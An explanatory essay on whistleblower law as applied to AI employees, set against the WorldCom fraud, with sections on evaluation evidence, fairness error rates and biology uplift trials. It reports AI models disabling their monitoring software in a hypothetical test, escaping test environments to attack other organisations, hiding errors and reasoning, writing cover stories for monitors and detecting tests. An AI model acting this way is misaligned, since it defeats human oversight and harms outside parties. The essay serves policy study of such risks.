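# Whistleblowing About AI Systems: Knowledge, Evidence and Disclosure

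## Ordinary whistleblowing and the case of an AI employee

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger there to a person or body able to act on it, such as a manager, regulator, legislator or journalist. Employers often retaliate by dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing the whistleblower, and whistleblower laws exist mainly to forbid this. The usual reasoning, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) sets out in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is that employees will keep quiet about crimes if they can be fired for reporting them, so the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies some interference with freedom of contract.

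An algorithmic whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in an algorithm or machine learning model, or in how an organisation builds and uses one. The term does not cover AI systems that report on their users, which raise separate questions about how they should behave.

Two cases from 2026 illustrate the range. In June, a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued it in California, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that he now heads an AI safety think tank. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, describes a worker at the US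 Department of Veterans Affairs whose data showed an AI tool hurting veterans' claims. The department approved his blog, then let him go, and by late September it had lost a bid to block him. Only the engineer was an AI employee, meaning he worked for a company that develops AI models.

### The five parts of a whistleblower law

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private employers. LawAI describes a patchwork of federal statutes for single industries such as railways and food processing, state statutes, and judge-made rules. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a law review article that made an early case for whistleblowing as an answer to secrecy around AI, counts whistleblower provisions in more than fifty federal statutes. Bloch-Wehba's *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* (2024) calls the existing protection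 in the technology industry "partial and haphazard". The laws differ widely in detail, but each has to settle the same five matters.

1. Whom the law protects. Employees, nearly always. Contractors, interns and unpaid advisers fall inside some laws and outside others. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, treat contractors as a central question for AI, since wider coverage makes companies more accountable but may oblige them to set up more reporting channels.
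2. What a person may report. Many laws cover only violations of law. Some also cover dangers: New York, for instance, protects reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, as Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, point out.
3. How sure the person must be. The usual test is reasonable belief. The whistleblower need not be right, but must have had good grounds to think so.
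4. Who may receive the report. Wilson and colleagues distinguish three levels: the employer, a government body, and the public, which includes the press. A law can protect a report to one of these and leave the same report to another unprotected.
5. What remedy follows retaliation. Typically the whistleblower sues or complains to a government agency, and if successful gets money, or the job back.

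A report that passes the first four tests is a protected disclosure: the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it.

### An accounting fraud

WorldCom was an American telecommunications company with business in more than 65 countries. The fees it paid other companies to use their networks, which it called line costs, were among its largest expenses. Under standard accounting rules, a company must treat such fees as an expense and subtract them in full from the profit of the period. It may not capitalise them, which would mean booking them as an asset and spreading the cost over later years.

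From early 2001 WorldCom's senior management had line costs moved into the capital accounts anyway, in amounts that kept earnings in line with Wall Street's forecasts. So the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, alleged in June 2002. The SEC's complaint sets the figures that WorldCom reported beside the true ones:

| | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|
| Line costs, 2001 | $14.739 billion | $17.794 billion |
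| Pre-tax result, 2001 | $2.393 billion profit | $662 million loss |
| Line costs, first quarter of 2002 | $3.479 billion | $4.276 billion |
| Pre-tax result, first quarter of 2002 | $240 million profit | $557 million loss |

The gap in costs is $3.055 billion for 2001 and $797 million for the quarter, and the gap in profit is the same to the nearest million. The two cost gaps add up to $3.852 billion, the sum that the *Report of Investigation* into WorldCom gives for the improper transfers. Anyone with the ledger and the accounting rules could repeat the proof by subtraction.

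Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, still defended the entries in a memo written the day before WorldCom's public admission. According to CRS's *WorldCom*, a research note for Congress, he reasoned that the company was paying for capacity it would need in future, which made the line costs a cost of obtaining customers, and the rules sometimes let a company capitalise such costs. The argument was poor, but both sides were at least arguing about the same rule.

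Clear proof did not make people speak up either. The *Report of Investigation* attributes the fraud's long run partly to "a lack of courage to blow the whistle" among other finance and accounting staff, as well as to inadequate outside audits and weak controls. An internal audit uncovered the transfers, according to the company's account in Light Reading's *WorldCom 'Explains' to SEC* (2002).

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) became law five weeks after WorldCom's admission, and its whistleblower section contains all five parts. Suppose it had been in force a year earlier, and an accountant at WorldCom had come across the transfers.

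She works for a company with securities registered with the SEC, so the act covers her employer. It also covers such a company's subsidiaries and contractors. She may report six kinds of conduct: mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, violations of SEC rules, and violations of federal law on fraud against shareholders. A false annual report falls under at least two of them.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates these complaints, explains the two-part standard of belief in its *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018). She must believe that someone has broken one of these laws, is breaking it or probably will, and a reasonable person with her training and experience must be able to share that belief. She need not name a statute, but her report must be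 specific enough for the company to investigate. A reasonable mistake does not remove the protection. Even if Sullivan's theory about future customers had been correct, the law would have forbidden WorldCom to fire her, as long as a competent accountant could have read the entries as she did.

She may take the report to her supervisor, to anyone in the company with authority to investigate misconduct, to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member or committee of Congress, but the list does not include journalists. If WorldCom fires her for it, she has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If there is no final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can generally take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. An employment contract cannot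 waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

This case is easy in large part because the accountant holds a document that proves the act, and everyone in her profession knows the rule that forbids it. Neither fact depends on how Congress drafted SOX.

### What a model is

An AI employee deals with a model, which is very different from a ledger. A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as an answer, a piece of code or an action on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. The function consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, developers run enormous quantities of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the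 weights to reduce its mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad store of information. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with feedback that rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

Engineers write the code that trains a model, but they do not write the behaviour that results. If an ordinary loan-screening program turns down everyone from a certain district, somebody wrote a rule to that effect, and an investigator can find the line. A trained model might turn down the same people without containing any such line. It contains a mass of weights, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a single weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. People find out what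 a model does mainly by running it and looking at the results.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The results depend partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring the behaviour out. The same model can also give different outputs for identical inputs, and good test results do not reliably predict performance in real use. Developers commonly publish some of their findings in a system card, a document they write themselves about a model's abilities, test results and safeguards.

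A product's name can cover several different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers also alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied, which produces multiple versions, and they keep updating after release. A test result applies to one version in one setup and may not hold for the version that customers use.

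Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model that it has not released to the public. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, has written that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, but they prefer a broader definition, under which a model counts as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even when customers can use it too. The narrow definition matters more for whistleblowing because the public cannot test a model that the company has not released.

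### Thirty earlier cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides a baseline for how whistleblowing tends to go. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, press reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range. For example, 15 of the 30 whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree and the education of five more was unknown, so the share is between 50% and 67%.

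At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% had "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning that they knew its general scope and nature (for example, that mass fraud was going on) but not necessarily the sum involved. Half first reported inside the organisation and half outside it, but by the last report at least 83% had gone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). Only four people (13%) are known to have sought anonymity.

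The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people whose reports succeeded, and mostly famous ones. That probably explains the low figure for anonymity, since named whistleblowers make better news stories. The insider figure may also be too high. Beri and Baker call it compatible with the SEC's finding that most of its whistleblowers were insiders, but the SEC's share was 62%. The range of 57–67% for retaliation reflects only gaps in the record. With a sample of just thirty, sampling error would widen it to roughly 37–83%, even if the two lists were a fair sample of all whistleblowers.

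Of these figures, the one for complete knowledge is the most relevant to AI, but selection has probably inflated it. Employees who saw only a fragment of the wrongdoing were less likely to succeed, and so less likely to end up on a list. Many such employees never report at all. For *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that those who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and if they had convincing evidence.

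No case in the sample involves a modern AI developer; the latest dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The findings on retaliation and on the shift from internal to external reports may well apply to AI developers, because they depend on how employers treat people and little on what the company makes. There is less reason to expect that an employee of an AI developer will usually know the general scope and nature of what has gone wrong.

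### From the ledger to the model

Suppose an AI employee is testing an unreleased model that her colleagues already use in their own work. In 3 runs out of 100, the model switches off the software that monitors it. Her managers decide to carry on, she thinks this is dangerous, and she reports it. Any whistleblower law has to settle the same five matters for her as for the accountant, and she has the same reasons to fear for her job. Her case differs from the accountant's in these respects:

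- what she knows, and how much of it anyone outside the company can see
- whether 3 runs in 100 amount to harm, or to a sign of harm to come
- whether any law forbids what the company is doing
- what the model's behaviour proves about the model, and about the people who built it
- who is competent to judge the evidence
- how much she may disclose, and to whom, when the evidence may itself be a trade secret (information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret)
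- whether her own expertise helps or hurts her claim to protection

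## What AI employees know and outsiders cannot see

Any outsider with the right training could have reached the accountant's conclusion by reading WorldCom's ledger. An AI employee's knowledge is harder to pass on to outsiders. Much of it is in records that only the company holds, her colleagues may have pieces she lacks, and some of it is judgement she has never written down.

### Secrecy and opacity

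In *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?*, Bloch-Wehba (2023) argues that legislators, regulators and the public often struggle to learn even the basics of the technologies they are meant to govern. Companies withhold this information by claiming trade secrecy and making staff sign broad nondisclosure agreements. Some also require workers to clear social media posts with the public relations department, restrict what they can open on internal systems (including colleagues' calendar entries), and monitor their keystrokes and personal devices. Companies do publish transparency reports, but these are voluntary and often incomplete. Bloch-Wehba writes in the longer article from which the essay is adapted that leaks have therefore become "the de facto source of crucial information" for outsiders.

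Whistleblowing is a lopsided source of information. If a statute protects people who report financial fraud but not people who report data breaches, the public will probably hear more about fraud than about breaches. How willing workers are to break a nondisclosure agreement also depends on how much they have to lose. Congress then reacts to whatever has just come out, which scholars call "fire alarm" oversight, and may neglect problems that nobody has leaked. The alternative is "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress regularly inspects a representative sample of conduct.

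Katyal adds a reason specific to algorithms, which is that people may not know an algorithm has excluded them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2018 complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that a Facebook tool let employers show advertisements for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. The ACLU had trouble identifying plaintiffs because, as its lawyer explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." A woman whom an employer turns down after an interview at least knows that she applied. Even if someone suspects an algorithm, its owner can refuse to let them inspect it because it is proprietary, and Katyal notes that courts have denied criminal defendants the source code of software that produced evidence against them. She concludes that some accountability has to come from inside companies, through codes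 of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers.

In these examples, outsiders are mostly kept from knowing by secrecy. Somebody at the company knows, or could look, so a whistleblower can disclose what the company will not. Modern models are also opaque. Nobody can read their weights to find out why they behave as they do, so an employee who can disclose that a model switched off its monitor in 3 runs out of 100 often cannot explain why it did so.

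### Six kinds of inside knowledge

The information AI employees can disclose falls roughly into six kinds. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that have to report the risks of their own use of models, lists many of the records in the table.

| Kind of knowledge | Who inside sees it | What trace it leaves | Can an outsider find it? |
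|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Testers; managers may see only a summary | Prompts, transcripts, scores, drafts of the system card | Partly, by repeating the test on a released model |
| Behaviour of unreleased models | Staff who test the model or work with it | Logs, transcripts, incident reports | Rarely, unless the effects reach other organisations |
| Internal deployment | Staff who use the model, and those who grant access | Permissions, access records, usage counts | Hardly; dates may come out later |
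| Training choices | The research team concerned | Code, configuration files, records of experiments | Symptoms only |
| Security gaps | Security staff, and sometimes anyone who works on the system | Audits, bug reports, e-mails | Often, if the system faces the internet |
| Distance between commitments and practice | Whoever does the promised work, or knows that nobody did it | Sign-offs and meeting notes, or just a missing record | The promise, yes; the practice, seldom |

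Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a developer's tests on it, but this may not be enough to check the developer's results, because developers sometimes measure dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version that lacks the public version's safety filters. Anthropic did so with its Mythos Preview model, in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. An outsider who repeats such a test on a filtered version may get refusals and learn little about the underlying ability. If a company runs eight tests and publishes five, only its staff know about the other three, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

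Outsiders depend mostly on the companies for information about how unreleased models behave. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced six incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Some of its systems had hidden their errors. Such incidents can therefore become public without a whistleblower, although the company chooses which ones to describe and how. Sometimes the staff do not know about an incident either. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times article, reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that models left their test environments and attacked other computer systems without the company's knowledge. In such cases, the evidence may remain in an unread log for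 days.

Internal deployment is even harder to see. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Outsiders know the first date because Anthropic later published it in the system card. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release. The public figure for GPT-5 is three weeks, but that is how long outside testers had access, and Delaney and colleagues warn that internal testing may have lasted longer. These dates don't show which systems a model could reach before release, or how many employees could use it without safety filters. Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. In that case, more of what matters would be visible only to employees.

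Outsiders can see only the effects of training choices. Developers commonly watch for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and they call the usefulness of this text chain-of-thought monitorability. It dropped in OpenAI's Astra-class models. Tomek Korbak was one of the people who looked for the root cause, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom the company had just dismissed. An outsider might notice that a model's reasoning had become less informative, but tracing that to a decision about training requires the company's own records, and in this case it took specialist work even for someone who had them.

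Security gaps are the exception, because outsiders can find some of them without a leak from an insider. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article carried by Business Standard, reports that independent researchers found bugs that let them view the internal communications of OpenAI employees, and other flaws that would have exposed the company's code and users' chat logs. But those researchers could probe only what was reachable from the internet, so they could not see, for example, whether a test was running without proper monitoring.

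Finally, employees can compare what a company promised with what it did. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Outsiders can read the plan and notice when a promised report fails to appear, but they can't readily see whether staff did the promised work. If nobody ran a test, there are no results to leak. Some departures show only in the order of events. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, has described sending the company's head, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures in an attempt to stop a deal with the Pentagon. As Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, Turner told the New York City Council that Google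 signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals, a detail the contract alone would not have revealed.

### Who holds which piece

The employee whose model switched off its monitoring software in 3 of 100 test runs would expect about 30 shutdowns a day if her colleagues gave the model 1,000 jobs a day and it behaved as it did in the test, which is a large assumption. An engineer on another team knows of a second monitor, which the model cannot reach and which stops nine out of ten such runs. The engineer thinks this monitor runs everywhere, and so expects only about three a day to get through. A manager who approved the deployment knows that the second monitor is off on the research cluster, where most of the jobs run, because it slowed the work down. The engineer therefore underestimates the danger, though the tester would overestimate it if the second monitor did run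 everywhere. Of the three, only the manager knows where the monitor is off, and he may never have seen the test results.

The roles of the three dismissed OpenAI researchers give some idea of how finely a real company divides such work. All three were on the safety side of the company. Korbak studied monitorability. Jasmine Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mikita Balesni worked on monitorability and on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. According to employees whose account 杨 relays, day-to-day security decisions lay largely with the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved.

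Fragments like these fall far short of the complete knowledge that Beri and Baker recorded in nearly all of their thirty cases, even if selection inflated that share. Companies also divide the work of ordinary frauds among employees, and many of WorldCom's staff probably knew nothing about the line costs. But an accountant who understood one of the false entries had found part of the fraud and could name the rule it broke. A worrying test result usually becomes part of wrongdoing only when someone with authority sees it and proceeds without an adequate safeguard, and the tester may not know who saw it or what safeguards exist.

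Having only a fragment of the evidence probably keeps some employees quiet, given how much convincing evidence mattered in Miceli and Near's survey. An employee may also assume, sometimes correctly, that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

Employees learn much more when they can talk freely inside the company, because a tester can ask the engineer. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI encouraged staff to raise safety concerns, disagree openly and draw on independent experts, and they worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to do so. If they are right, employees will know less even though nobody has deleted a record.

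### Judgement that nobody has written down

Outsiders could easily understand Frances Haugen's disclosures, an advantage that many AI disclosures will lack. In 2021 Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, as Bloch-Wehba recounts. The documents showed the company struggling with the many harms its products caused, and they included Facebook's own research, such as surveys of teenagers about Instagram. A parent or a senator could read that some girls felt worse about their bodies after using the app and see at once why it mattered. Haugen did not need to have done the research herself, and readers could follow the main findings without her help.

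Suppose an AI employee leaks one page of an evaluation, which shows that a model solved 4% of a set of hacking tasks, below the company's limit of 20%. A lay reader would take this as good news, but the tester knows that the model had only one attempt at each task. With ten attempts, each with an independent 4% chance of success, it would solve about 34% of the tasks (1 − 0.96¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since some tasks will stay out of reach however often the model tries, so the true figure would be lower. The tester can write this objection down, and another specialist can check it.

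Some of what an AI employee knows is hard to write down. After reading several hundred transcripts of a model failing a test, she may have a strong sense that it was close to succeeding, because it kept making some trivial slip or gave up oddly early. This is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can use more easily than they can explain. To turn it into evidence, she would have to run the test again with better tools and more attempts. That takes computing time and permission from the company whose test she doubts, and she may not be able to do it once she has left.

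Some tacit knowledge concerns how models generally behave. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that models "know when they're being tested" and that this is now a daily fact of working with them. People who use the models every day learn to take this into account when they see a good test score, but someone who receives only the score may not.

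Tacit knowledge can also concern how the staff work. According to Stan, Coxon told the New York City Council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. A review log might show that an engineer approved every change, but it would look much the same whether she had read every line or none. An approval two minutes after 4,000 new lines arrived would strongly suggest that she hadn't read them, but somebody has to know to look for it.

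### Three accounts from 2026

Three prominent accounts from the autumn of 2026 mix what people saw with what they expect or believe. The observations deserve more weight, because an employee's access helps her know what is happening now more than it helps her predict what will happen.

The New York Times reported in September that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. The employees wrote that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages. The employees also said that the company added no security protocols afterwards.

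Almost all of this is direct observation, and the most important part left a dated record. The warning came before the event, so it was not hindsight. The claim that the monitoring was inadequate is a judgement, but it comes from people who knew the tests. The e-mails do not show whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack, since a monitor may notice an escape without stopping it. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers report. The researchers who reported the bugs dispute the last point, saying that the company at first disregarded them. According to 杨, Pusateri also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster.

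Coxon, who testified on 5 October, had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He had directly observed the unchecked code and the models' awareness of tests. *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, a Chinese report of the hearing by 高, says he also described his last job as, in a sense, an attempt to automate himself. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the future because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Many news reports call him a whistleblower, but on this point he was warning about incentives rather than reporting a particular act of wrongdoing.

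Coxon also told the council that leading companies do not know how to keep AI systems from pursuing objectives that their developers did not assign, according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report. This claim about the state of the science is an expert's assessment, and other experts can agree or disagree with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had already supported Coxon's wider warning. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that when Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied that he was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was well placed to know whether a plan existed, so his reply is better evidence on that point than Coxon's statements.

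Coxon made headlines with his forecast that it is "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Their years in the industry may have made them better forecasters, but neither man had observed the event he was forecasting. The third witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He told the council that the company took days to discover the Hugging Face attack. This is an important factual claim, but he was no longer at the company to observe what happened.

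The companies' representatives answered mostly in terms of policy. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, asked to quantify the worst-case risk, said that she did not know and that it did not matter whether the figure was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Logan Graham of Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and said that the science of reducing risks needed relentless work. The council could have learned more by asking how many lines of code a reviewer approves in a day, which the companies could look up. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to appear only after the council threatened subpoenas, as 高 reports, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI ignored the subpoena it received.

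A second Axios report labelled *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published in November, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people who monitor them. These are claims about present behaviour, and transcripts inside the companies could confirm or refute them, although calling a piece of reasoning a cover story involves some interpretation. Outsiders can partly check the claim about power, because Anthropic and OpenAI have published mathematical results from unreleased models.

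Other statements in the report are predictions or opinions. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people, which do not exist yet, "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, or thought they were out of touch with the risks. The sources also disagreed with one another. Some thought the problem of control could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether.

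Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, which could mean a researcher who had read the transcripts or a colleague who had heard people argue about them. Some of the sources were outside the companies. Two dozen interviews also cannot establish how common a view is, because people who agree to talk to a reporter are not a random sample of the staff. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. At least that many employees support the petition's call, but the figure does not measure how many have seen a model misbehave.

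An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson partly agreed with the sources, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security work. Outsiders cannot easily check how long the delay lasted or what the company did with the time, and the people who know are employees.

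## When a measured result counts as harm

An AI employee who holds every relevant record may still struggle to show that anything is wrong. If a consultant bills for 500 hours and worked 300, the invoice is false, and nobody needs a theory of harm to say so. The claim "the model is harmful" usually combines a measurement with a standard. The measurement is what the model did in a particular test. The standard is how bad a result has to be before it counts as harm, and people can agree about every line of the logs and still disagree about that. A manager who thinks 3 shutdowns in 100 runs are tolerable doesn't have to dispute the tester's count. (Whether another 100 runs would give the same count is a separate question.)

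### Unequal error rates

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and turns down everyone it flags. An employee runs the model on old loans, where she knows who repaid, and calculates three figures for each group of applicants:

- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people who repaid whom the model flags anyway
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of defaulters whom the model misses
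- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who did default

The groups may also differ in their base rate, p, which is the share of all their members who default. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects the four:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any model. In a group of N people, pN default, and the model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of those who default. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who repay gives the false positive rate.

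In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, the model has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for both, but half of group A defaults and only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulted, and the model flags them | 350 | 140 |
| Repaid, and the model flags them | 150 | 60 |
| PPV | 350 of 500 = 70% | 140 of 200 = 70% |
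| FPR | 150 of 500 = 30% | 60 of 800 = 7.5% |

The employee reports that the bank would turn down reliable borrowers in group A four times as often as reliable borrowers in group B. The bank replies that flagged borrowers have a 70% chance of default whichever group they belong to. Both are right, and more data would not settle their disagreement.

Better engineering would not easily remove the conflict either. If the bank keeps the PPV at 70% and lowers group A's false positive rate to 7.5%, then under the equation group A's false negative rate must rise to 82.5%, so the model would miss most of its defaulters. If the bank instead raises group B's false positive rate to 30% and still catches 70% of defaulters, it wrongly flags 240 reliable people, and a flag in group B then means only a 37% chance of default. The bank can avoid the conflict only if the base rates are equal or the model's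 flags are never wrong.

A real dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe answered that the tool's PPV was the same for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the data supported both claims. In those records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even with the same PPV and FNR in both groups, this difference in base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed fewer of the black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap. The base rates are also disputable, because a group that the police watch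 more closely will have more recorded offences.

Somebody has to choose the measure to settle such a dispute, and the choice is legal or ethical. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The same error rates could be a serious injustice in one use and nearly harmless in another, depending on what happens to the people the model flags. Suppose the two groups in the table were defendants, and a high-risk score added ten months in jail. Those who would never have reoffended would serve an average of 3 extra months in group A and 0.75 in group B. That is a strong reason to care about false positives. But some courts and agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and there a false positive means someone gets help they did not need.

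Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* calls technical fairness methods "a limited tool" and proposes international human rights law as the standard because it already binds states. An employee of a welfare agency can therefore point to a legal duty. But human rights law doesn't settle whether the employee or the bank is right, since a general right to equality does not specify an error rate. Her report will be more useful if it gives the counts, names the measure, and describes how a flag affects people, because whoever decides can then apply a different standard to the same facts.

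### Help with dangerous tasks

Developers worry that models could help people make weapons. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task over existing tools, such as a search engine. Researchers generally give one group the model and another group only the existing tools, then compare the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble parts of the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic,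 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model.

The researchers' preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI models completed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The uplift, or ratio of these rates, was 0.79, which would suggest that the models made people slightly worse, but so few people succeeded that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with models did better at four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

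People have interpreted these results very differently. Some conclude that hands-on skill is the real barrier and that chatbots cannot teach it, and both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Others think the trial was too small to support strong conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also found that people with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, which matters if someone with more than eight weeks would have finished.

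Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, conclude that mistakes by mid-2025 models explain part of the low uplift. They reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which 60 people with models had properly begun. The original coding credited 56 of them with requesting the right materials, but by the end only 29 were using the right materials and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. People who saw through bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory, so the 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with good advice. The paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience was never much of a safeguard, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory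 skills.

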